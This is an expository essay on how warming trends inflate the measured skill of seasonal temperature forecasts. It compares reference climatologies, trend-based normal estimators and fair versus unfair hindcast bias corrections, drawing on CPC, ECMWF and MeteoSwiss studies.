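Wulff, Vitart and Domeisen (2022), in *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill*, tested how trends affect the estimated skill of forecasts for the weeks ahead. They generated artificial pairs of forecasts and outcomes containing a trend, and scored the forecasts against a climatology that assumed no trend. Estimated skill rose with the share of the variance that the trend explained, for both categorical and continuous forecasts, even when the trend in the forecasts was the wrong size. They found the same increase in ECMWF's extended-range forecasts. The effect is currently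 strongest in the Tropics, presumably because temperatures there vary little from year to year, so a given amount of warming explains a larger share of the variance.

Wulff and colleagues also point out that verifiers of categorical forecasts assume a constant climate in both the reference probabilities and the thresholds between categories. A verifier can correct either one. The town's forecasts can be compared with a reference of 53% for passing the old threshold, or 33% for passing a new one. Using the 53% reference with the new threshold would be as bad a mismatch as the original.

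In *Influence of Trends on Weeks 3-4 Temperature Prediction*, Cheng, Albers and colleagues at NOAA's Physical Sciences Laboratory scored two forecasting systems for 2017 to 2022, first against a fixed 30-year normal and then against a "fair-sliding" climate from the 20 years before each forecast. They concluded that the fixed normal could inflate the skill. A backup slide headed "But maybe we are kidding ourselves" compares one of the models with a pure trend forecast.

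The share of forecast skill that comes from the trend varies greatly by region. Langvatn and Tjernström (2025), in *Assessing the impact of spatial scale and temporal trends*, correlated ECMWF's May forecasts of summer temperature with the actual temperatures from 1993 to 2024, before and after removing a straight-line trend from both series. Most of the correlation disappeared for Europe, but more of it remained for the Greater Horn of Africa. Because they tested one forecasting system and one start month, and removed only a straight-line trend, the contrast between regions is more reliable than any exact share.

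### The Climate Prediction Center's record

CPC's seasonal outlooks are the best-studied case. Livezey and Timofeyeva (2008), in *The First Decade of Long-Lead U.S. Seasonal Forecasts*, verified the first ten years of these outlooks, which were issued up to a year ahead. They found that skill hardly changed with lead time, except in the cold season during a strong El Niño or La Niña. Skill based on the present state of the ocean and atmosphere should decline with lead time, so the nearly constant skill had to come from something that persists through the year. They concluded that it came from long-term trends, almost entirely due to climate change.

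Nearly all the remaining skill came from strong El Niño and La Niña winters, up to 6.5 months ahead for precipitation and more than 8.5 months ahead for temperature. Other possible sources were too weak or unreliable to detect.

Collins, Unger and O'Lenic (2009), all CPC scientists, argued in *Predictibility of seasonal and interannual variability from the long term trend* that nobody had rigorously tested how much skill came from trends and how much from independent patterns of climate variability. Their concern was reasonable, because a slow ocean cycle and a warming trend can look alike over ten years. The lead-time evidence does show, however, that the skill came from something that changes slowly.

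In *An Analysis of CPC's Operational 0.5-Month Lead Seasonal Outlooks*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2012) examined 15 years of outlooks issued half a month before each season. They too found that trends and El Niño were the main sources of skill, and that temperature forecasts scored better than precipitation forecasts largely because of the trend. They also found that the forecasters had considerably underestimated the warming.

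A rule for drawing the maps may have contributed. CPC forecasters left an area at equal chances unless the probability of the favoured category reached 40% somewhere in it (van den Dool 2012). If warming had raised the chance of an above-normal season to 38% throughout an area, and nothing else favoured either side, the map would have shown 33%. The climate models also contributed, because some ran with constant, outdated greenhouse gas concentrations, which gave their forecasts a cold bias (Cai et al. 2009).

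In 2006 CPC began giving its forecasters an objective first guess that combined several statistical and dynamical tools, including the average of recent years. O'Lenic, Unger and colleagues (2008), in *Regional and Seasonal Improvements in the Skill and Value*, reported that on past data this raised the share of the temperature map with a favoured category by 11 percentage points in spring and 55 in winter. They attributed the large increase partly to the trend.

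*Evaluating CPC's Operational Seasonal Temperature Forecasts* (Baxter 2016) scored every seasonal temperature outlook the Climate Prediction Center issued from 1995 to 2016 on a grid over the contiguous United States, using the normals in force at the time. It also scored a constant forecast of above-normal temperatures for every place and season. The official outlooks had an average Heidke score of 13.01, while the constant forecast averaged 21.33.

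The always-warm forecast's Heidke score of 21.33 means that above-normal temperatures occurred about 48% of the time, even though CPC updated its normals during the period. This forecast did better than the official forecasts over most of the country, by a margin that grew for seasons further ahead. The official forecasts did better in parts of the Northwest and the far south, where El Niño and La Niña matter most. When compared over time, they did better only when observed temperatures were cold.

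The comparison slightly disadvantages the official forecasters. Equal-chances areas add nothing to a Heidke score, so the always-warm forecaster gains by naming a category everywhere. The official forecasters averaged 24.36 where they favoured a category, but Baxter gives no always-warm score for those areas alone. Baxter cites an earlier comparison by Peng and colleagues that was limited to such areas, and it found that the average of the last ten years still beat the official outlooks.

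The Heidke score also ignores probabilities, and Baxter acknowledges this by calling the always-warm forecast better "at least in a deterministic sense". An always-warm forecaster who claimed 100% certainty would have had a Brier score of 0.52 for above normal (lower is better), nearly twice the 0.27 from always saying one-third. Always saying 48% would have given 0.25. If the 48% came from a simple shift of the whole temperature distribution, a forecaster who knew the shift would have had a ranked probability skill of about 0.08, against roughly 0.02 for the official outlooks. Nobody knew the 48% figure in 1995, so a forecaster working then would have scored lower.

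More recent scores are higher but hard to interpret. For April to June 2026, the Climate Prediction Center (CPC) lists a temperature score of 68.30 for the 83.62% of the map where forecasters favoured a category, and 57.11 for the whole map. An always-warm forecast would also have scored 57.11 if above-normal temperatures had covered 71% of the country. CPC doesn't list an always-warm score beside its own, but readers can easily calculate one from its free archive of observations.

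Scores for single forecasts also vary widely. The Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Monthly Verifications* lists a score of 25.43 for June 2026 in places where the forecast favoured a category. The score for March was 95.48, which means the forecasters were right at 97% of such places. The center's *Alaska Seasonal Forecast Verification* lists a score of only 5.41 for the winter 2024–25 temperature forecast.

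NOAA's official performance measure smooths out such swings by averaging over 48 months, but a forecaster who always predicts warmth keeps an advantage. The measure counts only areas where forecasters favoured a category. NOAA's *U.S. Temperature Forecasts Skill 2.0 (Updated Observational Dataset)* reports that the agency had to replace its scoring data because the old set had developed a cold bias across much of the West. Under the old data, a forecaster who relied on the warming would have lost points for correct forecasts.

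### Five candidates

A verifier has at least five simple forecasts to choose from.

| Reference forecast | What a verifier learns by using it | Main weakness when the climate is warming |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen climatology, such as 1991–2020 | Whether the forecast improves on the official normals | Forecasters get credit for warming that has already happened |
| Updated climatology, such as the last 10 or 15 years | Whether the forecaster knows more than the recent frequency | It still lags, and a short window is noisy |
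| Persistence: the coming season will be like the last one | Whether the forecaster can anticipate a change | It repeats one season's accidents along with the warming |
| Trend baseline | Whether the forecaster knows anything beyond the warming | A line through a short record can overshoot |
| Always "warm" | Whether the forecaster's category calls beat the simplest guess | It has no probabilities, so it only suits scores that count hits |

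Van den Dool defines skill as the improvement over a control forecast, usually climatology, which he describes as "supposedly known to the user". On that view, the verifier has to ask what the user would have assumed without the forecast. The official normals are a fair guess at that assumption for someone who uses them in a budget, but a poor one for a farmer who remembers the last ten summers.

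Persistence is the usual standard for weather forecasts, where tomorrow often resembles today. It is harder to use for seasonal forecasts. Suppose the town's Julys are independent of one another and the average has risen by half a standard deviation. A forecast that each July will fall in the same category as the previous one will be right 40% of the time, for a Heidke score of about 10. After a rise of a full standard deviation, the score is 34. Because the Julys are independent, persistence scores above zero only because warm Julys have become common. It is still a weak reference, since always forecasting a warm July scores 29 and 57 in the same two cases.

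Updated climatologies and trend baselines overlap. CPC's forecasters use the average of the last ten years, which they call "optimal climate normals", as their trend tool. This average is centred about five and a half years before the season being forecast, so it runs slightly cold in a steadily warming place. Extending a straight-line trend to the coming season removes the lag but adds uncertainty about the slope. In either case the verifier should fix the window before looking at the scores, because someone who tries enough windows will find one that makes any forecaster look good.

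Developers of forecasting models often use another model as the reference. In *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, Fahad and Singh (2026) trained a neural network on data from 1999 to 2019 to refine a physics-based model's forecasts, then tested it against that model's raw output for 2021 to 2025. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the ranked score from a few categories to a whole distribution. The physics model supplies four forecasts per start date. Compared with those, the network's temperature error was 25.6% lower with four generated forecasts and 34.0% lower with 90. Part of the 34.0% improvement comes from the reference having only four forecasts. The test measures only what the refinement adds, so neither result shows whether the network would beat a ten-year average.

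### Does skill from the trend count?

*Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2022) separates two sources of skill. Skill from initial conditions comes from starting a model close to the present state of the ocean and atmosphere, which narrows the range of likely outcomes and favours one part of it. Skill from forcing comes from influences such as greenhouse gases, which can shift the whole distribution. The shifted distribution may be as wide as the old one, in which case it does not indicate whether the coming year will be warm or cool by the new standard.

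They showed the difference with a simple statistical model of yearly global temperature, in which each year depends on the previous two plus random noise. In some experiments they added warming of 0.02°C a year, and in some they started the forecasts close to the simulated "observed" temperature. They made 150 forecasts of 20 years for each experiment and compared their squared error with the error from using the original, unwarmed climate as the forecast.

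With good starting values and no warming, skill lasted for about five years and then fell to roughly zero. With warming and no starting values, skill began at zero and grew steadily. With both, it began high, declined as the starting information wore off, and then rose again. By the second decade the average forecast no longer followed year-to-year changes, but its skill score was still rising. Risbey and colleagues add that forecasts started in the present decade will "invariably" show skill in temperature against a climatology of the past three decades, because they start warmer.

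The two sources overlap because the climate's response to forcing depends partly on its current state. Risbey and colleagues think this overlap is probably modest.

The argument for counting trend skill is that users benefit from it. Someone who plans for the 1991–2020 average will order too much heating fuel in most winters, and a forecast that includes the warming corrects this mistake even if the forecaster knows nothing else about that winter. Livezey and Timofeyeva traced most of the skill to the trend but still held that the forecasts could be "unambiguously valuable" to many users. A forecaster who left out the warming to keep trend skill out of the score would give users worse advice.

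The argument against crediting outlooks for capturing the warming trend is that users could correct for it themselves with a ten-year average, which is quick to calculate and beat the official outlooks. Baxter concluded that outlooks which capture the trend inadequately can add little value. A forecaster who relies on the trend will also do worst in cold seasons, when a fuel supplier most needs a warning. Cheng and colleagues found that the ten-year average was not good at predicting cold events, and that the forecast models were also better at predicting warm events than cold ones.

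Three forecasters for the town illustrate the disagreement. Above-normal Julys now happen 53% of the time, and the first forecaster knows only this rate. The second can tell which years are more likely to have an above-normal July but still believes the old base rate, and so forecasts 43% in half the years and 23% in the other half. Above-normal Julys actually follow those forecasts 63% and 43% of the time, respectively. The third knows the current base rate and can also tell which years are more likely to be above normal.

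| Forecaster | States | Brier score | Skill against 33% | Skill against 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the trend | 53% every year | 0.249 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Knows only the season | 43% or 23% | 0.279 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Knows both | 63% or 43% | 0.239 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Against the frozen reference, the first forecaster looks far better than the second and nearly as good as the third. Against the updated reference, the first has no skill, as it should, but the second has negative skill. The second and third forecasters sort equally well, each with a resolution of 0.01, and the gap between their scores comes entirely from a calibration error of 0.04. So the verifier has to split the score into calibration and resolution, as well as update the reference, to isolate seasonal knowledge.

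The second forecaster would do well if the categories were the terciles of the current climate. The 43% and 23% forecasts would then be calibrated, and their skill against one-third would be about 0.045. For this reason, Baxter recommended that CPC explore issuing forecasts relative to a current climatology, so that errors in handling the trend no longer mask whatever the forecasters know about the season. He also proposed dropping equal chances from the temperature maps and showing separately the parts of the forecast due to the trend, slow variations over decades, and the year itself. Users who already know about the warming could then subtract it.

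Cheng and colleagues describe the remaining choice as either including the trend to maximise skill or accepting a lower score from a model that may tell cold from warm better. Including the trend seems right for a forecast that people will act on, because they need the actual probability. A claim that forecasters can predict individual seasons needs to be tested against a trend baseline, which is harder to beat. A verifier can serve both purposes by publishing the forecast's raw score next to the scores of the official normals and the trend baseline.

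Hamill and Juras recommend checking the method before using it by confirming that a climatological forecast scores zero. When the record has a trend, the verifier can also score an imaginary forecaster who states only the current base rate at each date. The first forecaster in the table above does this and scores 0.13, which accounts for most of the third forecaster's 0.17.

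## Estimating the base rate that holds now

To update the reference forecast, a verifier needs the chance of the event in today's climate, which nobody can observe. The town has only one July a year, so the verifier has to estimate that chance from past Julys. The older Julys come from a cooler climate, and there are too few recent ones for random variation to average out.

### How many years to average

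Suppose the town's July average rises steadily by b degrees a year, and individual Julys scatter around it with standard deviation σ, each independent of the others. The verifier uses the mean of the last N Julys as an estimate of next July's average. The middle of that window lies (N + 1)/2 years before next July, so the estimate is too cold by b(N + 1)/2 on average. The luck of individual years adds a variance of σ²/N. The expected squared error is therefore

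E(N) = b²(N + 1)²/4 + σ²/N

A longer window increases the first term, the lag, and reduces the second, the noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives N²(N + 1) = 2σ²/b². Unless the window is very short, N + 1 is close to N, and so

N ≈ (2σ²/b²)^(1/3)

For warming of 0.03°C a year and σ of 1°C, the best window is 13 years. Because of the cube root, doubling the trend shortens it only to about eight years. The error also changes little near its minimum. It is 0.127 for ten years, 0.121 for 13 and 0.124 for 15, but 0.208 for five.

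Fitting a straight line to the last N years and extending it to the next one removes the lag but adds uncertainty about the slope. If the warming is linear, the estimate's expected squared error is σ²(4N + 2)/(N(N − 1)). The table compares four estimates of the town's July average in 2026.

| Estimate | Too cold by, on average | Squared lag | Noise | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2020 normal | 0.62°C | 0.378 | 0.033 | 0.412 |
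| Mean of the last 30 years | 0.47°C | 0.216 | 0.033 | 0.250 |
| Mean of the last 13 years | 0.21°C | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Straight line through the last 30 years | 0 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The 13-year mean and the line have nearly equal errors here, and the line is more accurate when warming exceeds about 0.037°C a year. Both have less than half the error of the official normal, whose error comes almost entirely from lag.

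Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends*, worked out a more general version of this trade-off. They measured the trend as a fraction of σ and estimated the average for the last year of the window, or for ten years later. Their results for independent years are:

| Trend per year | Best window, last year | Squared error | Best window, ten years later | Squared error |
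|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 27.5 years | 0.05σ² | 22.1 years | 0.09σ² |
| 0.03σ | 13.4 years | 0.11σ² | 8.9 years | 0.29σ² |
| 0.05σ | 9.6 years | 0.15σ² | 5.7 years | 0.56σ² |
| 0.10σ | 6.2 years | 0.23σ² | 3.0 years | 1.54σ² |

By convention in statistical meteorology, a squared error of up to 0.25σ² is acceptable. Averages of any length exceed that limit ten years ahead unless the trend is weak. Many U.S. regions had seasonal trends of one to three standard deviations over 30 years, or roughly 0.03σ to 0.10σ a year.

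Real years are slightly correlated. When a warm year tends to follow a warm year, averaging cancels less noise, so the best window is longer. If the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.3, the 13.4-year window becomes 15.8 years.

### From an average to a probability

A verifier has to convert the estimated average into the chance of an above-normal July. In the town, a July is above normal if it is warmer than 24.43°C. By 2026 the average has reached about 24.6°C, so the true chance is 57%. The mean of the last 30 years gives an estimate of about 39%. The 13-year mean gives 49% on average, but random variation in those 13 Julys means the estimate typically falls between 38% and 60%.

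Counting how many of the last 13 Julys were above normal is simpler. But a count ignores how far each July was from the threshold, so its standard error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 11 when the temperatures themselves are used. It would take about 20 years of counts to match the precision of 13 years of temperatures. Using temperatures requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, here a normal curve whose spread stays the same while its centre moves. *Up-to-date probabilistic temperature climatologies* (2015), a study supported by NOAA, takes the distribution approach. It gives updated normals as whole probability distributions, from which a user can read the changing chances of hot and cold extremes.

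### The estimators in use

The simplest estimate is CPC's optimal climate normal. Livezey and colleagues reported that its window was fixed at ten years for temperature and 15 for precipitation. A fixed window suits some places better than others, and their theory recommends a separate one for each place and season. But a verifier who chooses those windows by trial and error can easily be fooled. *Statistical Significance of Long-Range Optimal Climate Normal Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts* (1996) points out that the best of 30 windows, from one year to 30, looks misleadingly good on the data used to pick it.

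Exponential weighting uses weights that fade with age instead of cutting off at the edge of a window. The latest year gets a weight α, the year before α(1 − α), and so on. For next July the lag is b/α and the variance σ²α/(2 − α). In the town, the best α is about 0.15 and the squared error is 0.121, the same as for the 13-year mean. The error depends on how far back the weights reach on average, and the smoother shape does not reduce it in this case.

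The "hinge" is a line that stays flat until 1975 and then rises or falls at a constant rate. Livezey and colleagues chose this shape because smoothed global and hemispheric temperatures changed little from around 1940 to the mid-1970s and then rose almost linearly. The flat part fixes the height at which the slope begins, so the 35 or so earlier years improve the estimates for later years. If the town's climate followed this shape, a hinge fitted to 1940–2025 would have a squared error of only 0.066. Part of that gain comes from using all 50 years of warming, since a plain line through the same 50 years would have an error of 0.082.

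Proietti and Giovannelli (2025), in *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies*, look for a compromise between a flat average and a line. Their filter shrinks the trend adjustment towards zero, by an amount chosen to minimise the squared error. A stripped-down version shows why this works. Take the 30-year mean for the town and add only a fraction θ of the correction that the fitted slope calls for. The squared error is then

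0.033 + 0.216(1 − θ)² + 0.107θ²

This estimate equals the 30-year mean when θ is 0 and the straight line when θ is 1. Its error is smallest at θ = 0.67, where it is 0.105, lower than the error of the 30-year mean, the straight line or the 13-year mean. The best θ depends on the unknown trend, so a verifier would have to estimate θ and would lose some of this gain.

One can also regress local temperature on smoothed global temperature instead of on time. This assumes that the town warms by a constant number of degrees for each degree of global warming. The estimate can then follow a bend in the global record that a straight line through time would miss. Like the hinge, this method takes the shape of the trend from a larger area, where there is less noise. It works poorly for variables that do not follow global temperature closely.

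### How the estimators did in tests

Livezey and colleagues compared the hinge with a straight line on simulated records. They generated 2,500 series of 75 years for each level of correlation between neighbouring years, with no trend up to 1975 and a steady one afterwards. They fitted the line to 1975–2004 and the hinge to 1940–2004, extended both to 2014, and found that the hinge had the smaller error at every lead. They also worked out how many years ahead each method stays within the 0.25σ² limit:

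| Correlation between neighbouring years | Hinge | 30-year line | Best-window mean, trend 0.03σ | Best-window mean, trend 0.05σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 years | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

These results favour the hinge partly because the simulated climate included a hinge. Real records are a harder test. Two 2013 studies, one by Wilks and one by Wilks and Livezey, used the methods to project years left out of the fitting.

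Wilks and Livezey (2013), in *Performance of Alternative “Normals” for Tracking Climate Changes*, tested eleven alternatives to the 30-year average on U.S. seasonal temperatures for 2006 to 2012. The mean of the last 15 years performed best overall, although hinges with the change point fixed at 1975 did well in spring and summer. A hybrid that used a hinge where the trend was strong enough and the 15-year mean elsewhere offered a good balance between squared error and bias.

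The ranking depended on the quality of the data. Weather stations move and replace instruments, and climatologists correct the records for these breaks (homogenisation). The most striking example in *Redefining Normal Temperatures* (Livezey and Hanser, 2013) is the cold-season record at Broken Bow, Nebraska, which showed cooling before correction and warming after it. *Tracking Climate Change* (Livezey, 2014) summarised both 2013 studies. On uncorrected regional averages, the 15-year mean had by far the lowest squared error. On corrected station records, the hinge and the 15-year mean each did best in five of the 12 combinations of region and season. Across all the data, the hinge had the smaller bias, and the 15-year mean was generally too cold.

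The seven-year test was short and covered an unusual period. Livezey and Hanser note that cold-season warming in the United States stalled between the winters of 2007–08 and 2010–11. A recent average handles such a stretch better than a rising line does, so it is more impressive that the hinge matched the recent average on corrected data.

Because the 1975 change point might look like an arbitrary choice made with hindsight, Wilks and Livezey also tried versions that estimated the change point from each record. These did substantially worse. A short, noisy record has many plausible bends, so the estimated change point will often be a product of chance. Letting the line slope before 1975 made little difference.

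In a longer comparison from MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, Scherrer, Begert and Croci-Maspoli (2023, *Eine neue Beschreibung des Klimaverlaufs und Bestimmung des aktuellen Klimazustands*) joined Swiss temperatures from 1864 to 2020 to 45 climate simulations running to 2099. For each year, they applied nine estimators using only data up to that year, then compared each result with the 30-year mean centred on that year, half of whose data came from later years.

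In recent decades the official normals, which are updated every ten years, were up to 1°C too cold, and a 30-year mean updated every year was up to 0.7°C too cold. The ten-year mean was 0.2–0.3°C too cold during strong warming. Three methods had almost no bias: a straight line through the last 30 years, a smooth curve called a spline, and local linear regression, which fits a line that gives nearby years the most weight. Regression on Northern Hemisphere land temperature did at least as well over 1957–2020, with a typical error of −0.01°C, compared with −0.11°C for regression on global temperature.

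Scherrer and colleagues preferred local linear regression overall because it also suits variables other than temperature and is easy to explain. Scherrer, de Valk and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Estimating trends and the current climate mean in a changing climate*. MeteoSwiss now uses the method for its published trend line, which put the Swiss climate of 2024 about 1°C above the 1991–2020 mean. The Swiss and American results conflict less than they appear to, because the Swiss tests used a strongly warming series and emphasised bias, whereas the 15-year mean had the lowest squared error in the United States, a measure that also penalises noise.

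All the trend methods assume something about the recent shape of the warming. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) applied estimators to five global temperature records and found close agreement on how warm the world is now, but flexible methods gave substantially higher recent warming rates than methods with a fixed form fitted to the period since 1970. This difference hardly matters for next July's base rate, which depends mainly on the current level because one year's warming is small. It matters more for an outlook ten years ahead, because an error in the rate accumulates over the decade.

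### Trends from climate models

Seasonal forecast models provide another estimate of the trend. They include rising greenhouse gas concentrations and start each forecast from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere, so in principle they could predict a change that extrapolating past temperatures would miss. A model's average error is easy to remove by subtracting the mean difference between its hindcasts and the observations, but an error in its trend remains, and the resulting bias grows with distance from the middle of the hindcast period.

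Merryfield and Hudson (2020), in *WGSIP Prediction Capabilities Project*, show how errors in a model's warming trend distort forecast probabilities. A trend error of 0.2°C a decade adds up to 0.4°C after 20 years. In their example, a plausible error changes a correct 51% chance of an above-normal season to 71% if the model warms too fast, or 31% if it warms too slowly. They compared 25 models with three sets of observations and found that systems from about 2010 and earlier tended to warm much too slowly, especially over land.

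More recent systems tend to have the opposite error. Patterson, Befort and colleagues (2025), in *The Representation of Surface Temperature Trends in C3S Seasonal Forecast Systems*, examined eight systems from Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, over 1993–2016. Seven warmed faster than the observations. On average, the eight systems warmed by 0.21°C a decade in the northern winter and 0.22°C in summer, compared with 0.17°C and 0.19°C in ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. If that winter gap had persisted, forecasts of global temperature corrected against 1993–2016 would now be almost 0.1°C too warm, and regional errors could be larger.

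In the northern summer, the models warmed too much over the tropical Pacific, the tropical Atlantic and the southern mid-latitudes. In the northern winter, most of the excess warming came from the northern mid-latitudes. Central Africa, however, warmed more in ERA5 than in many of the models.

Some of these differences may be luck, because another run of the same years with the same greenhouse gases would have had a somewhat different trend. Thomas, Woollings and Dunstone (2025), in *The Role of Internal Variability in Seasonal Hindcast Trend Errors*, measured this variation in a model that made 40 forecasts for each start date from 1981 to 2022. They built a 42-year series by picking one forecast at random for each year, calculated its trend, and repeated this 10,000 times. The spread in global trends was about a sixth of the warming observed over the period. They concluded that researchers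 who compare only the average of a model's forecasts with the observations can find trend errors that don't exist.

Patterson and colleagues used the same kind of random draws, with 1,000 series for each system. Over most land areas, the observed trend fell within the range of those series, so a verifier cannot confidently say that a model's trend for a particular town is wrong. The global excess is harder to dismiss because seven of the eight systems share it.

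Collins, in *Climate change aware bias correction and calibration of global climate models*, tested adding a statistical estimate of the trend to model output at the Climate Prediction Center. In a set of North American models over 1991–2020, he found that trend errors appeared in the first month of the forecast. In some seasons, notably autumn, a straight-line trend alone correlated better with the observations than the models did. Adding the estimated trend to the models' output raised the Heidke score. The ten-year mean helped more in winter and the straight line more in autumn, when the trends were greatest. For a base rate, this favours taking the trend from observations and using the models to predict how the coming season will differ from it.

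### Errors that keep the same sign

An out-of-date estimate is wrong in the same direction year after year, so its errors do not cancel for anyone who relies on it repeatedly. With the 1991–2020 normal, 73% of Julys in the town now come out warmer than the estimate, compared with half for an unbiased one. Livezey and Hanser describe a gas company that plans for colder winters than it gets. It expects to sell too much gas, sets its price per unit too low, earns less than its regulator allowed, and then has to ask for new rates.

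A quick check for bias is to count the Julys that were warmer than the estimate. If the estimate were unbiased, at least eight of ten would be warmer only 5.5% of the time. But this check would miss a 0.6°C bias more than half the time. Such a bias gives each July a 73% chance of being warmer than the estimate, and eight or more are then warmer in only 47% of ten-year records.

When a trend changes direction, even good methods make runs of errors. All nine Swiss estimators made considerable errors in the early 1950s, after the warm 1940s, and again in the 1980s, after the cool 1970s. Regression on large-scale temperature erred in the same direction as the others. Scherrer and colleagues say that avoiding these errors would have required accurate forecasts of the next few years.

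### Chasing a few unusual years

An estimate can also fail in the opposite way, by moving with every unusual year. Suppose the town's latest July was 3°C warmer than the trend implied, but nothing about the climate had changed. The table shows the effect on the estimate for the following July.

| Method | Weight on the latest year | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last 30 years | 3% | 0.10°C |
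| Hinge since 1940 | 6% | 0.19°C |
| Mean of the last 13 years | 8% | 0.23°C |
| Straight line through the last 30 years | 13% | 0.40°C |
| Exponential weighting with α = 0.15 | 15% | 0.45°C |

An odd year at the end of the record affects the line more than it affects the 13-year mean, because it tilts the line. Odd years at the start also tilt it. The winters of 1976–77 and 1977–78 were unusually warm in the western United States and brought record cold to the east. Livezey and colleagues found that lines starting with those winters overestimate the warming in the east and underestimate it in the west, which makes warming across the country look more even than it has been. Those two winters affect the hinge less because it is also fitted to decades of earlier winters.

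El Niño and La Niña also distort short averages. Most of the last ten winters were La Niña winters, so in a place that La Niña cools, a ten-year mean partly reflects that cooling and is a poor starting point for forecasting a winter with a very strong El Niño.

CPC's forecasters had the reverse trouble in the great El Niño winter of 1997–98. Their forecast for the western United States was too cold, and they traced the whole bias to their failure to allow for the warming. For the next two winters, both with strong La Niñas, they used the hinge to separate the two influences. Livezey and colleagues describe the steps for January to March 2000:

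1. Fit a hinge to each region's January–March temperatures through 1999.
2. For each past La Niña winter, calculate how far the temperature fell from the hinge.
3. Extend the hinge by one year to estimate the average for 2000.
4. Add the La Niña departures to that average, which gives a set of possible temperatures for the coming winter.
5. Count how many fall in each tercile category, and smooth the results across neighbouring regions.

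The usual method, which used the La Niña winters without adjustment, gave a very different map. The hinge map closely resembled the warm winter that followed. This comparison covers only one winter, and the forecasters had put the change point at 1966. Livezey and colleagues note that a change point in the mid-1970s would have favoured warmth over an even larger area.

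## Testing on past seasons and recalibrating the probabilities

Forecasters replace a model long before it has produced enough forecasts for them to judge it. They therefore rely on hindcasts, which are forecasts the model makes for past seasons, usually from the past 20 to 30 years, and score them as though they had been issued at the time.

Hindcasts are easier than real forecasts because the people who make them already know what happened. Developers may have tuned the model on the same El Niño that later appears in the test, and they can give it observations that arrived too late for a real forecaster to use. In *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021) use the term "artificial skill" for skill that hindcasts have but real forecasts could not achieve. They traced much of it to the routine removal of a model's average error.

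### How later data leak into a hindcast

As a forecast runs, a climate model drifts from the observed ocean state towards its own climate, which may be warmer or colder than the real one. The average error therefore changes with lead time, so forecasters calculate and subtract it separately for each calendar month and lead time.

Suppose a model's six-month forecasts for the Niño-3.4 region ran 1°C too warm on average before 1999 and 2°C too warm from then on. A forecaster working in 1999 would have subtracted 1°C, the average error up to that point, and issued forecasts that were still 1°C too warm on average. A verifier who subtracts the 2°C average error of the later years removes the whole bias and gets a better score, but no forecaster could have made that correction in 1999 because those errors had not happened yet.

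Risbey and colleagues call a correction unfair if it uses any observation from after the forecast began. They compared an unfair correction with three fair ones on nine climate models, using 1982–1998 as the training period and 1999–2016 as the test period.

| Correction | Years used to calculate the model's average | Could a real forecaster use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | The test period, 1999–2016 | No |
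| Fair | The training period, 1982–1998 | Yes |
| Fair-sliding | The 17 years up to the current forecast | Yes |
| Fair-all | Every year from 1982 up to the current forecast | Yes |

Many verifiers try to justify the unfair correction with cross-validation, which leaves the year being forecast out of the average. Risbey and colleagues quote World Meteorological Organization guidance that this is best practice. When they left out as many as seven years around each forecast, the results hardly changed, because the remaining years still came from the test period and had much the same bias.

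Cross-validation also makes trend lines look more accurate than they would be in real forecasting. A verifier who leaves out 2005 and fits a line through the other years from 1991 to 2020 is interpolating, whereas a forecaster working in 2005 had to extrapolate. In the town from the earlier sections, a line through 30 years has an expected squared error of 0.033 at its midpoint and 0.140 one year past its end. To avoid this, the verifier can forecast each year in order, fitting everything only to the years before it.

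### El Niño models against a simple regression

Risbey and colleagues compared the models with a straight-line regression that contains no physics:

forecast Niño-3.4 = a + b × (Niño-3.4 in the starting month)

The coefficients a and b differ for each calendar month and lead time. To decide which forecaster was better, they used a test that DelSole and Tippett, in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, had introduced to climate forecasting. The verifier starts at zero, takes a step up whenever forecaster A comes closer to the outcome than forecaster B, and takes a step down whenever B comes closer. After N forecasts, of which A won K, the walk has reached

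d = K − (N − K) = 2K − N

If the forecasters are equally good and the results are independent, each step is like a coin toss, and d falls within ±1.96√N about 95% of the time. For 30 winters the limit is 10.7, so A needs at least 21 wins to exceed it. The test works with any rule for picking the winner of a single forecast and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. But it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, so a forecaster that is usually slightly closer can win despite a few terrible misses.

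At a three-month lead, four of the nine models were about level with the regression under the fair corrections, and the others did slightly worse. Under the unfair correction, the weaker models caught up, and most scores fell within the range expected from chance. ECMWF's SEAS5 was the best model at short leads, but by six months its skill was indistinguishable from the regression's.

The choice of correction also changed the models' ranking. Two models from NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory were among the most skilful under the unfair correction and among the least skilful under the fair one. Applying the same unfair correction to every model can therefore still favour some models over others.

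Risbey and colleagues then compared each model's forecasts under the two corrections. At a lead of six months, the unfair version was more accurate for almost every model, and for four of them it was more accurate about 80% of the time. The Niño-3.4 box had cooled slightly between the two periods, while the models' forecasts at longer leads had become warmer. As a result, some fair forecasts were off by as much as 1.5°C, three times the threshold for declaring an El Niño. At leads beyond three months, most of this offset came from the change in the models' bias and little from the change in the climate.

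The statistical significance is less certain than the test suggests. Neighbouring months share the same El Niño, so about 200 monthly comparisons count as far fewer independent ones. DelSole and Tippett tried several adjustments for this overlap, but forecast errors were still correlated after 12 months, and the conclusions depended on the adjustment. If only one comparison a year were independent, a forecaster would need to win in 14 of 18 years, or 78%, for the result to be significant. The unfair correction's 80% win rate would meet that threshold, but the difference between the regression and a slightly worse model would not.

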